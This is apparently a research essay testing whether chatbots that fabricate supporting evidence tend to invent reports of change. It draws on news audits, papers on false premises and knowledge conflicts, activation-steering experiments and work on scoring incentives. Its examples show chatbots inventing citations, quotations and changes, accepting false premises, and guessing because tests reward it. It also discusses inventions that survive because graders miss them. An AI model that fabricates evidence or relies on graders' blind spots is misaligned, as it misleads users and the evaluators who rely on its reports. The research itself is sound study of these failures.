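| Shropshire and parts of Dorset "have implemented" bird-flu zones where poultry must stay indoors (ChatGPT) | All of Great Britain was in a zone, and the places named had no order to keep birds indoors | Report of change (new policy) |
| A link to a Wikipedia article on the EU's enlargement goals for 2040 (ChatGPT) | Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists | Citation, no change |
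| It would become illegal to buy disposable vapes (Gemini) | The new law banned selling and supplying them | Real change, misreported |
| Police reopened a murder inquiry after a man's exoneration (ChatGPT) | The new inquiry began while his appeal was under way | Real change, wrongly dated |
| The law prohibits surrogacy in Czechia (Perplexity) | The law neither prohibits nor permits it | Standing claim |
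| Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU (Gemini) | The quotation was not in the cited source | Quotation, no change |
| Francis is the pope (ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini) | Leo XIV had succeeded him | Missed change |
| NATO has 30 members (Copilot) | It had 32 | Missed change |

Of the inventions, only the bird-flu zones clearly count as a report of change, because a place that has implemented a zone did not have one before. This example is partly true, since the authorities had introduced prevention zones. The model attached them to particular places and added a requirement to keep birds indoors. The EU goal does not count as a report of change, because a goal for 2040 describes a hoped-for future.

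The vape answer shows why coders need a category between true and fabricated. British law on disposable vapes was changing, but the model misstated the change. If the answer came before the ban took effect, the rule against counting future changes would also exclude it. Similarly, a new murder inquiry did open, but the model put events in the wrong order. This suggested that the police had waited for the court, which the BBC's journalist considered unfair to them.

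Forum AI gives two more examples of this pattern. Gemini gave the 2026 increase in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Grok wrote that American assessments had found no effective Iranian navy or air force still operational, when public reporting described Iran's forces as weakened. In both cases the model exaggerated a real change. Exaggerating a real change may be a separate tendency from inventing one, and coders who did not distinguish them would count too many invented changes.

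The toolkit also includes a change that never happened at all. When asked why the name had changed to the Gulf of America, ChatGPT confused the Gulf of Mexico with the Persian Gulf and described a renaming of the Persian Gulf. But the question had already mentioned a name change, so the model only had to apply it to the wrong gulf.

The EBU and the BBC chose these examples to illustrate types of error, and the table includes only some of them, so its proportions can't be used to estimate how often chatbots invent changes. The exercise does show that the coding scheme can be applied to real answers, and that the hardest decision is often whether the chatbot invented the change itself or only a detail of it.

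### Why missed changes do not refute the hypothesis

The pope and NATO answers look like strong evidence for the sceptic, because in both the model described an old situation and left out a real change. There are many similar answers. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany after he had left office. Copilot reported that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

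But the hypothesis concerns only what models invent, and the models invented nothing in these answers. NATO did once have 30 members, and Copilot correctly cited a 2023 Canadian news story that gave this number. Such errors would count only against the broader claim that chatbots generally exaggerate how much has changed. The same model could easily present outdated information as current when it has not learned of a change, and invent a change when it has to support a false claim.

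A missed change becomes relevant when the model invents evidence for its outdated answer. If ChatGPT had supported its answer about the pope with a made-up May 2025 interview with Francis, the interview would be fabricated evidence that reported no change. If models often defend outdated answers this way, they produce many fabricated standing claims, and the hypothesis is less likely to be true. The published audits do not show how often this happens, because they classify each answer as a whole.

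Counting fabricated and outdated statements together can hide a real tendency. Suppose that 30 of 100 fabricated supports report a change, compared with 20% of true supports. If an analyst adds 100 outdated statements, of which 5 report a change, the combined rate is 35 out of 200, or 17.5%. That is slightly below the rate for true supports, although the rate for fabricated supports alone is ten percentage points above it. The EBU's page for its study combines errors in this way when it describes a fifth of answers as having major accuracy problems "such as hallucinated and/or outdated information". That summary is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot, but it cannot show whether chatbots tend to invent news of change.

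### What a fair count would need

Charlotin's database is a partial model for testing the hypothesis, because it separates invented cases from outdated ones. For one Kansas case from January 2026, Charlotin recorded three fabricated cases, two misrepresented ones and one real case that a later court had overturned, which is listed under "outdated advice". The database also counts individual items within a filing, as a test of the hypothesis should. It does not record whether an invented case was supposed to have changed the law, or how many genuine cases the same filing cited.

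Researchers could add both. A filing that mixes invented and genuine cases provides a natural comparison, since both kinds of citation serve the same argument in the same dispute. Coders would note whether the filing presented each case as overturning, replacing or introducing a rule. One drawback is that a person may have found the genuine cases without AI. Another is that legal filings consist largely of citations, so the result might not apply to other kinds of support.

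For a more general count, researchers would ask models for evidence supporting true and false claims, using the same models, subjects and wording for both. One group of people would check each piece of evidence and class it as true, outdated, distorted, fabricated or impossible to verify. A second group, who did not know these verdicts, would decide whether each piece reported a change, because coders who expected invented changes might find them in ambiguous sentences. Analysts could run the comparison twice, treating all the unverifiable evidence first as true and then as fabricated. If the results differed, the study would not settle the question.

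Matching the subjects matters in practice, because assistants in the EBU and BBC audit had the most trouble with fast-moving stories. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If fabrications also cluster in subjects where much is changing, a simple total will mislead. In this invented example, coders have examined 200 fabricated supports and 200 true ones:

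| Subject | Fabricated supports that report a change | True supports that report a change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and office-holders | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Geography and science | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Both subjects | 50 of 200 (25%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The bottom row's apparent support for the hypothesis comes entirely from the mix of subjects. The difference of ten percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 18 points) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rates within each subject are identical. Three quarters of the fabricated supports concern rules and office-holders, while three quarters of the true ones concern geography and science.

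A real tendency would appear within the rows. If 40% of fabricated supports about rules reported a change and 30% of true ones did, a study would need about 360 supports of each kind on that subject alone to detect the difference reliably (5% significance, 80% power). It would need more if several supports came from the same answer, because a model that has reported one change may be more likely to report another. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of supports per answer and ρ is the correlation between them. With three supports per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about 500 of each kind.

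That is easily achievable, since the EBU and BBC's journalists rated six times as many answers in a single project. Most of the effort would go into checking the evidence. To class a piece of evidence as fabricated, someone has to establish that the council did not vote or that the official did not say the words, and a small town's records may not be online.

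## Whether the request or the model supplies the report of change

Invented evidence is easier to check when researchers have chosen the falsehood themselves. In several experiments, researchers chose a false claim and led a model to support it. Most of these experiments had other aims, such as testing how easily false documents mislead a model, but some of the papers print sample passages that anyone can code.

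A passage reveals a model's own tendency to report change only if the model could have presented the evidence in another form. If a researcher asks for a news story in which parking in Marlow Bay becomes free after 6 pm, the story will report a change because the request specified one. If the researcher asks only for evidence that parking is free after 6 pm, the model could write a price list instead. How much the existing samples can show about this tendency therefore depends on how much choice their designers left to the model.

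### Evidence written to order

The most restrictive method is to swap names in a true sentence. One such swap produces a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. A false sentence made this way reports a change only if the true one did. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model wrote ten versions of "fake supporting facts" for each question, but it could alter only one sentence in each. The prompt in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lets the model write whole new statements against a real finding, but instructs it to modify the findings, cite different methods or turn to other variables. "A larger trial found no effect" would fit that instruction, though it describes a result rather than a change.

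Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, left the form of the evidence much more open. They asked ChatGPT questions, such as who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is, and had it answer with reasons. They then replaced each answer with another of the same type, in this case Demis Hassabis with Jeff Dean, and told ChatGPT to make up evidence for the new answer. A separate program discarded passages that did not support the new answer.

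The post of chief scientist changes hands, so that passage would be a good place to look for an invented succession, but the paper does not print it. It does print ChatGPT's evidence that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania. The passage cites a government website that lists Néma as the capital, and places the royal palace and the seat of government there. These are all claims about how things are, not about a change. ChatGPT had already given Paris as the capital, so it could have reconciled the two answers by writing that the government had moved. Its true passage about Paris comes closer to reporting a change, because it begins by explaining why Paris "was chosen" as the capital.

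In another printed example, the evidence ChatGPT wrote on instruction is the true evidence. ChatGPT had wrongly named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the replacement answer was the real producer, Otto Preminger. Coders therefore can't assume that the passages written on instruction are the false ones.

ChatGPT's first answers may be more useful for testing the hypothesis. In the larger of the two question sets, it answered 44.6% of 14,267 questions correctly and 44.4% incorrectly, and every prompt asked for reasons. This gives roughly 6,300 passages of each kind before filtering, all from one model and one form of request, which did not ask for anything to be invented. Coding both groups would come close to the comparison the hypothesis requires.

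One drawback is that at least nine of the 16 relationships covered by the questions, including birthplaces, parents and film directors, concern facts that can't change, so every explanation predicts few invented changes for them. The other is that a wrong answer can come with true reasons. For example, ChatGPT supported its answer about Ransohoff by correctly describing him as a co-founder of the production company Filmways.

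### One invented prize in three versions

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 2.86 million facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced part of each to make it false. They then had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct write evidence for the false claims in the style of a Wikipedia entry, a news article or a book.

Each fact has three false versions. The "misinformation" version is simply untrue. The "temporal" version adds a future date, and its prompts call for a realistic picture of that future. The "semantic" version redefines the subject, as if the name belonged to somebody else. When a temporal passage reports a change, the designers specified it, so the passage is not evidence that the model itself tends to invent change. Some of the claims also contain a change before the model writes anything, because the sentence templates include "was replaced by" and "was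 repealed by".

The paper prints a full set about the actress Anne Hathaway. The true claim is that she received an Emmy, and the false one is that she received a Hugo Award, a prize for science fiction and fantasy:

| Version of the false claim | Hathaway's description in the prompt | Style | What the model invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | American actress | News | She wins with her first novel and crosses over from acting to writing |
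| Temporal (20 April 2033) | American actress | Book | She turns from acting to fiction in 2032 and wins the next year |
| Semantic | American writer | Book | She publishes a novel and wins the next year |

Winning a prize doesn't distinguish the invented evidence from the true evidence, even if it counts as a change, because the true passage also reports a win, an Emmy in 2010 for a voice role in *The Simpsons*. A change of career does distinguish them. The model invented one both times the prompt called Hathaway an actress, but not the one time it called her a writer.

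The reconciliation view predicts this pattern. A change of career explains why an actress would win a science fiction prize, while a writer's prize needs no explanation. The news style could also have contributed, since the misinformation passage opens with "a surprising turn of events", but the temporal passage describes the same change of career in the style of a book.

One set of passages cannot settle the matter, and these three may not be independent, because they all mention the same invented novel, *Stellar Echoes*. Within each style, the collection's misinformation and semantic prompts differ only in their description of the subject. Researchers could therefore test the idea on a large scale by selecting pairs in the same style and checking whether the model invents more changes when the description fits the claim badly.

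Comparing the false passages with the true ones would be less fair. The news prompt specifies well-researched evidence with quotes and data for a true claim, but a narrative with fictional interviews, events and data for a false one. If the false passages contained more changes, the words "narrative" and "events" could be the reason.

Su and colleagues give another false passage, about the engineer Daniel Rousse of the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal. The model had to support the claim that he worked for the Technical University of Liberec in the Czech Republic. It wrote that he took his doctorate in Liberec, then returned to Canada and joined the Montreal school. The reported change makes the false connection compatible with his real job. Su and colleagues attribute the mention of that job to the model's existing knowledge.

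The example is weak evidence. The claim uses the past tense, "worked for", which allows for a later job, and the true passage about Rousse also describes his career in stages. Su and colleagues printed the false passage because it was the only ambiguous one among the 200 that volunteers checked, so it is not typical of the collection.

The filtering may also have removed many passages of this kind. One program rejected evidence that did not clearly support its claim, which eliminated 28% of the remaining misinformation passages and 35% of the temporal ones. For the 553,117 complete sets, another program kept only false evidence that contradicted the true evidence. A passage that invents a change to make the two compatible would probably fail that test. Anyone counting invented changes should therefore use the larger collection of 7.45 million passages, which skipped the second filter, or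 generate new passages and leave them unfiltered.

### Questions that contain a false premise

In the experiments on false premises, the question contains the falsehood, and the model is not told to support it. A model that accepts the premise may invent nothing, or only the details, as with the "famous meeting" between Nietzsche and James Watt.

Suzgun and colleagues ran a test of this kind as part of their audit of commercial chatbots, published in May 2026. They took news events that the BBC had covered for American and Canadian readers over four days in February and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to alter one fact in each question, such as who had done something or when. They then gave the questions to four other chatbots, with web search switched on and six answers to choose from. On ordinary questions these chatbots were right 88% to 96% of the time. On the altered ones they did much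 worse:

| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 therefore did not object to 64% of the false premises, which Suzgun and colleagues describe as accepting fabricated facts. They count every failure to object, even when the chatbot still chose the right answer. Grok 4 must have chosen the right answer without objecting in at least 11% of cases, since it answered more questions correctly than it flagged. All four chatbots have successors, and Suzgun and colleagues call the results suggestive because the study used one way of writing false premises, in one language.

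The audit does not sort the false premises by form, but the paper prints three of the altered questions:

- One credits the Heritage Foundation with an estimate that 53% of a set of policies had been started or completed. The figure came from another organisation, so the error is a false attribution.
- Another asks about the make-up of the group that survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The options describe the people who died, so the error is a confusion of two groups.
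- The third states that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and asks for his birth name. It was his father who had died.

Only the question about Jackson contains a false report of change. The question writers added "Jr." to a true report of Jesse Jackson's death, which turned it into a false report of his son's death. GPT-5 answered that the son's birth name is Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., which is a true standing claim. It should have objected to the false news, but it neither invented nor repeated it. This case therefore counts as a false change only if the count includes premises the model accepted, not just what it wrote.

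Coders can avoid this problem by counting only changes that the question does not mention. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the council make evening parking free in March?" If the chatbot replies that the council acted after complaints from shopkeepers, it has invented the complaints, but the user supplied the new rule. If the user had asked, "Why is evening parking free?", the chatbot would have introduced the change itself by giving the same reply. False premises that describe a standing state are therefore a better test, provided that researchers also ask why true states exist. Both kinds of question invite an account of past events.

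### Premises that a model can use

Whether a model questions a premise may depend on whether the premise helps it answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school arithmetic problems. Some supplied a number the model could use, such as "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". Others supplied nothing useful, such as "Given that Jones was born in Ohio". Both versions of the problem asked for the total in dollars, although the original gave no price.

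Given the birthplace, one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. Given the price, the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. Across four models of up to 26 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), usable premises made a model 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the problem could not be answered. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, the smallest Gemma model said so for 85% of the useless premises and 55% of the usable ones, and the largest for 91% and 79%.

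Madiraju points out that these answers are not necessarily mistakes. Nobody had told the models to reject premises in the question, and a person who hears "given that each costs $3" would normally do the sum. The result is more worrying when the premise comes from a retrieved document, because the user has not chosen to assume it.

A report of change often contains details a model can use, such as the price and date in "The council raised the charge to £3 in March." A model asked for the cost of parking might adopt that report for the same reason that it adopted Jones's $3, but "The charge is £3" supplies the price just as well. The premises in the printed examples describe how things are without reporting a change, so the experiment gives no reason to think that models adopt reports of change more readily. A direct test would put the same number in both kinds of claim and compare how often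 models object.

The models sometimes added a false attribution. In a version of the experiment based on short encyclopedia passages, some replies presented the questioner's invented number as part of the source, with words such as "The passage states". Because the number came from the questioner, the model had invented a source for the claim and not a change in the world.

Models of similar size also vary widely in how often they accept false premises. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, asked models 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about the properties of things that do not exist. Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters, gave a confident answer to 69% of them. Three comparable models did so for 7% to 26%. A question about a property invites a standing claim, so the models in this experiment also had little opportunity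 to report a change instead.

Pandey and colleagues then had the Apple model answer each question several times and withheld the answer if the attempts disagreed. Confident inventions fell from 75% to 3%, which implies that the model seldom made up the same answer twice. Repeated attempts could also help researchers study what kind of evidence a model invents. If a chatbot defended free evening parking by citing a different invented council decision each time, the details would be arbitrary but the kind of story would be stable. If it alternated between decisions, price lists and quotations, researchers could learn little from a single answer about what it tends to invent.

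### Steering a model to the wrong answer

A model can also be pushed to support a falsehood that appears in neither its instructions nor the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* by altering the model's internal calculations. They studied whether a model settles on its answer before it starts writing its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before the answer.

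They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The questions were whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a short puzzle, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, before the model had written a word, the researchers recorded its activations, the long list of numbers that it computes at each token. They averaged these lists over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

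w = (mean activations before "yes") − (mean activations before "no")

The result, w, is called a probe. If the activations for a new question point in a similar direction to w, the probe predicts "yes". Cox and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In every model, the AUC was at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social questions, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. It was lower for logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88, probably because the models worked out more of the answer while writing.

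Prediction alone does not show that this direction affects the answer. So the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its activations at every token it wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This is called steering. It often reversed the answer, and it did so more often than adding a random direction of the same length. The model then had to get from a question it could answer correctly to a conclusion that was wrong. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, sorted the reasoning by whether its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them:

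| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Incoherent reasoning |

Confabulation has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. The model states something false, and its wrong answer follows from that statement. In non-entailment, the model makes only true statements, but they do not support its answer. In a random sample of 200 steered answers, the judge labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as incoherent (which the paper calls "hallucination") and 5 as sound. When it judged the same answers again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The model therefore reached a wrong answer without inventing support for it in about a fifth of the sample.

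In the paper's main example of confabulation, the model judged whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it began with a true premise and answered correctly, but with steering it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. That claim reports no change, and it contradicts what the model would otherwise have written about him. A report that Messi had switched from football to basketball would have supported the same answer without denying his earlier career.

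Cox and colleagues also print six randomly chosen traces, their term for the written reasoning. Two are confabulations. In one, the model defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing and describing it as generally commendable, which is a standing claim. In the other, it misread a puzzle about a golf tournament and placed Ada above Mel instead of below, but it did not report that the order had changed. Two traces are incoherent, one about birds on a branch and one about a wish to be disabled, and neither reports a change. The remaining two, about the price of limes and the age of cars, contain no false premise.

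None of the three printed confabulations reports a change. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because three cases without a change are compatible with a true rate as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Inventing a change would also help little in most of these tasks. A puzzle about fruit prices involves no past events, and whether an action is acceptable seldom depends on what happened last year.

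The prompts may also have shaped the inventions. Each contained four worked examples, which gave the model a pattern of reasoning to copy. If the sports examples began by naming an athlete's sport, "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" would follow that pattern but name the wrong sport.

The researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes" without changing an earlier decision. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, steering reversed hardly more answers than steering in a random direction did. The strongest current chatbots also reason at length before answering, so the results may not carry over to them.

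The method is still promising because the model produces its own support for an answer that nobody has asked it to defend. Researchers could apply it to questions about rules and office-holders, without worked examples. If a model has been trained on the fact that Helen Marsh chairs the harbour board, they could ask it whether Tom Pell does, steer it towards "yes", and see whether it writes that Pell is the chair or that he replaced her. They would need to compare these reasons with the ones it gives for true "yes" answers about other boards, adding a random direction in those cases to check that the disturbance alone does not change the form of the reasons.

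The table below sets the form of each printed sample beside the freedom that the model had:

| Set-up | Freedom over form | Form observed |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: make up evidence for a swapped answer | High, but many of the facts cannot change | Standing claims (Néma as the capital of France) |
| Su and colleagues: support a false claim with no date | Medium, because the prompt sets the style and may call for events | A change of career when the prompt describes an actress, none when it describes a writer |
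| Su and colleagues: support a claim dated in the future | Low, because the prompt calls for a future scenario | A change, partly by design |
| Suzgun and colleagues: answer a question with an altered fact | Low, with six fixed answers | A false death from the question writers, a standing claim from GPT-5 |
| Madiraju: solve a problem with an unsupported premise | Low, because the premise supplies the number | A calculation, and sometimes a false attribution to the source |
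| Cox and colleagues: reason towards a steered answer | Medium, with free wording but worked examples and yes-or-no questions | No report of change in three confabulations |

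## Whether invented changes persist because they are hard to check

Reports of change could be common in fabricated evidence even if models have no special tendency to invent them. Developers train models not to give answers that graders mark as wrong, and users and editors catch some of the remaining errors. If invented changes are harder to catch than invented claims about how things stand, they will make up a growing share of the errors that survive.

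In the harbour board example, a grader whose records list Helen Marsh as chair can reject the statement that Tom Pell has been chair since 2020. If those records end in December, they do not contradict "Pell replaced Marsh in March". The reconciliation view also relies on this compatibility, but it requires the model to favour sentences that fit what it has learned. Under the selection argument, the model could produce both kinds of sentence at random, and the graders would create the imbalance. No published study appears to have tested this for reports of change.

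### How checking could change the mix

Suppose that a proportion c of a model's inventions report a change. Let s₁ be the share of those that survive checking and s₂ the share of other inventions that do. Then:

share of changes after checking = c × s₁ ÷ (c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₂)

Suppose 10% of inventions report a change. If checking removes 20% of these and 60% of the rest, invented changes rise to 18% of the inventions that remain, even though there are fewer of them than before.

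Training lowers the probability of the kinds of answer that graders marked down, rather than deleting individual sentences. It can therefore select for inventions that are hard to check only if the model generalises from the graded answers to other inventions of the same form.

The selection argument holds only if checkers accept claims that they can neither confirm nor refute, but checkers could instead reject such claims.

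### How models judge news they cannot check

The test of 975 news passages in *One Fabrication Is Enough* shows what models do when someone asks them directly. Each passage dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. These are the shares that each model called fabricated:

| Passages | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-5.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 68.1% | 19.9% | 41.7% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
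| Invented | 100% | 91.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.9% |

A model that called every passage fabricated would also score 100% in the bottom row, so that row alone doesn't show that the models detect fabrication well. One passage in five was invented, so only about 35% of the passages the models flagged were invented. If one passage in 100 were invented, the same error rates would lower that figure to about 2%.

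Zhang and Stadie, who ran the test, conclude that this is not detection, because a model that can check neither real news nor invented news cannot tell them apart. A model that treats an unfamiliar event as a sign of fabrication is reacting to novelty, so it will catch nearly every invention but also reject a great deal of real news.

Novelty can't explain the whole result, because the genuine passages were also new to the models. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of five passages was invented, they identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Something in the passages therefore distinguished them, possibly that every invented passage reported a notable event, while some of the genuine market news was routine commentary. But a grader usually sees one claim at a time and does not know how many are false.

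If graders were this suspicious, checking would remove invented changes instead of preserving them. Suppose that 20 of 100 fabricated supports and 20 of 100 true ones report a recent change. Both graders in this example catch half of the invented standing claims and accept all the true ones. The lenient grader accepts 90% of recent changes, true or false. The suspicious grader rejects them at the rates in the study:

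| | Changes among surviving fabricated supports | Changes among surviving true supports |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 20% | 20% |
| After the lenient grader | 31% | 18% |
| After the suspicious grader | 1% | 12% |

The lenient grader creates the tendency the hypothesis describes, and the suspicious grader creates the reverse. It is unknown which is closer to the graders developers use. The study cannot settle this, because all its passages were news and it never compared a report of change with a standing claim.

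The wording of the grader's task probably matters a lot. When three of the same models made forecasts from sets of passages that included an invented report, they gave the invented event as a reason in 95% of cases and questioned whether it was real in 6%. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes forecasting systems built on small open models that cited invented articles as "recent confirmed developments". A grader that only has to say which of two answers is more helpful may be just as unlikely to question an invented report.

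### A real change that ChatGPT denied

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* quotes *Wired*'s account, in which ChatGPT went on to attribute the "confusion" to such things as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also rejected the report, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

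ChatGPT defended a false claim here with remarks about headlines and misinformation. These are general statements about how false beliefs arise, so they are standing claims. It could have invented a change instead, for example that American officials had announced the capture and then withdrawn the announcement. That it did not is weak evidence, because someone who maintains that nothing has happened has little need to report a change.

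The denial does count against the idea that chatbots report change everywhere. Like the outdated answers in the EBU and BBC audit, it suggests that a model without fresh information describes the world as its training text did. Such a model should rarely report a change when nobody has challenged its answer.

But the same habit could lead to an invented change in other circumstances. What ChatGPT had learned about Maduro agreed with the claim it was defending, so there was no conflict to explain. If a model has learned that Marsh chairs the board but has to defend the claim that Pell does, an invented succession would reconcile the two. A model can therefore reject real changes and still readily invent others, provided that it does so mainly when the claim conflicts with what it has learned.

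The size of the change matters too. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a reported change is real:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of such a report if true ÷ chance of such a report if false)

Suppose a report is 50 times as likely if the change happened as if it did not. If a particular president's capture had a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, the report raises it to only about 0.5%. If a council had a 5% chance of changing its parking hours, the same kind of report raises that to about 72%. A careful reader with only old information to judge the reports by could doubt the capture and believe the parking change. Chatbots do accept smaller false reports. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, they failed to flag between 20% and 64% of the altered facts in questions about the news.

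### Why scoring rewards guessing

Selection could explain which inventions survive, but not why models invent things instead of admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common scoring methods teach models to guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

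Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave only partial credit.

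A penalty of L points for each error changes the calculation:

guessing: p − (1 − p) × L

abstaining: 0

Guessing now pays only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). These are the expected scores for guessing, and any negative figure means that abstaining would be better:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
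| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that test designers state the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. For a confidence threshold t, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is t ÷ (1 − t), which is 3 when t is 75%.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and their ranking depends on the scoring rule. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. Any penalty above about 0.04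 points per wrong answer puts the newer model ahead.

Telling models about the penalty for wrong answers helps somewhat. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions. With a penalty of one point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero even when told the rule, so they would have scored higher by never answering. All four now have successors.

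### From guessing to reports of change

This research gives a good reason why models guess, but it does not explain why their guesses would describe a change. On a test that grades only the answer, "Pell chairs the board" gets the same mark whether the model supports it with an invented vote, an invented statistic or nothing.

The form of the supporting evidence can affect an answer's score only if graders read that evidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such preferences to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during later training, so a plausible invention may score higher than an admission of ignorance. "In March the council moved the end of charging to 6 pm" may well sound more confident than a vague statement about evening parking, but a numbered section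 of an invented parking code also sounds confident.

The selection argument adds that graders may catch some forms less often than others. Suppose that a grader accepts every true support and catches a false one with probability q. It gives a point to everything it accepts and deducts L for each invention it catches. The expected score for offering a support is then:

1 − (1 − p) × q × (1 + L)

Suppose a support has a 10% chance of being true, and the model gains one point if the grader accepts it, loses one if the grader catches it as false, and scores zero if it abstains. If the grader catches 80% of false standing claims, offering one scores −0.44 on average, so the model does better to abstain. If the grader catches only 30% of false reports of change, offering one scores 0.46 on average. Training on these scores would discourage invented standing claims and encourage invented changes.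 A penalty for errors would reduce invention overall if graders caught everything, but when they catch fewer false reports of change, it could raise the share of inventions that are hard to check.

Graders miss some errors. Kalai and colleagues (2025) note that language models used as graders may mark an incorrect bluff as correct. But nobody has compared how often graders miss errors in reports of change and in standing claims, so the idea that guessing leads models to invent changes remains untested.

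A grader may sometimes find a false claim that something is still the case harder to catch than an invented change. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade answers about recent events. They warn that the grader could give a high mark to the answer that the boxer George Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year and the grader had the correct date. The false answer sounds reasonable because it was true until recently.

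Developers can also reduce inventions about recent events, without checking any of them, by training a model to decline questions about the period after its cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, telling them not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they did not know. They identified the date after which each model's performance dropped sharply, then counted how often it declined or evaded questions about later news. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95%, Grok 4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32%, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 13%.

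These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the spread among them shows that a gap in knowledge does not alone determine whether a model invents. The best of them would produce few invented answers about recent events to select from. However, the questions were directly about events, often with a date, and the instructions encouraged refusal. A user who asks how a chatbot can be sure about parking hours mentions no date. The chatbot could bring up a recent council decision unprompted, and training it to decline questions about recent events might not prevent that.

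### What web search changes

The selection argument is strongest when neither the model nor the grader has access to new information. With web search, either can look for the council's decision and reject the invention if a report says the council kept the old hours. More often they will find nothing, because newspapers seldom report that a council has not voted.

What an empty search means depends on how likely a real event would be to leave a trace. Call that probability r, and suppose that the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand and that a search never turns up support for a false one. Then:

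P(true | nothing found) = (1 − r) ÷ (2 − r)

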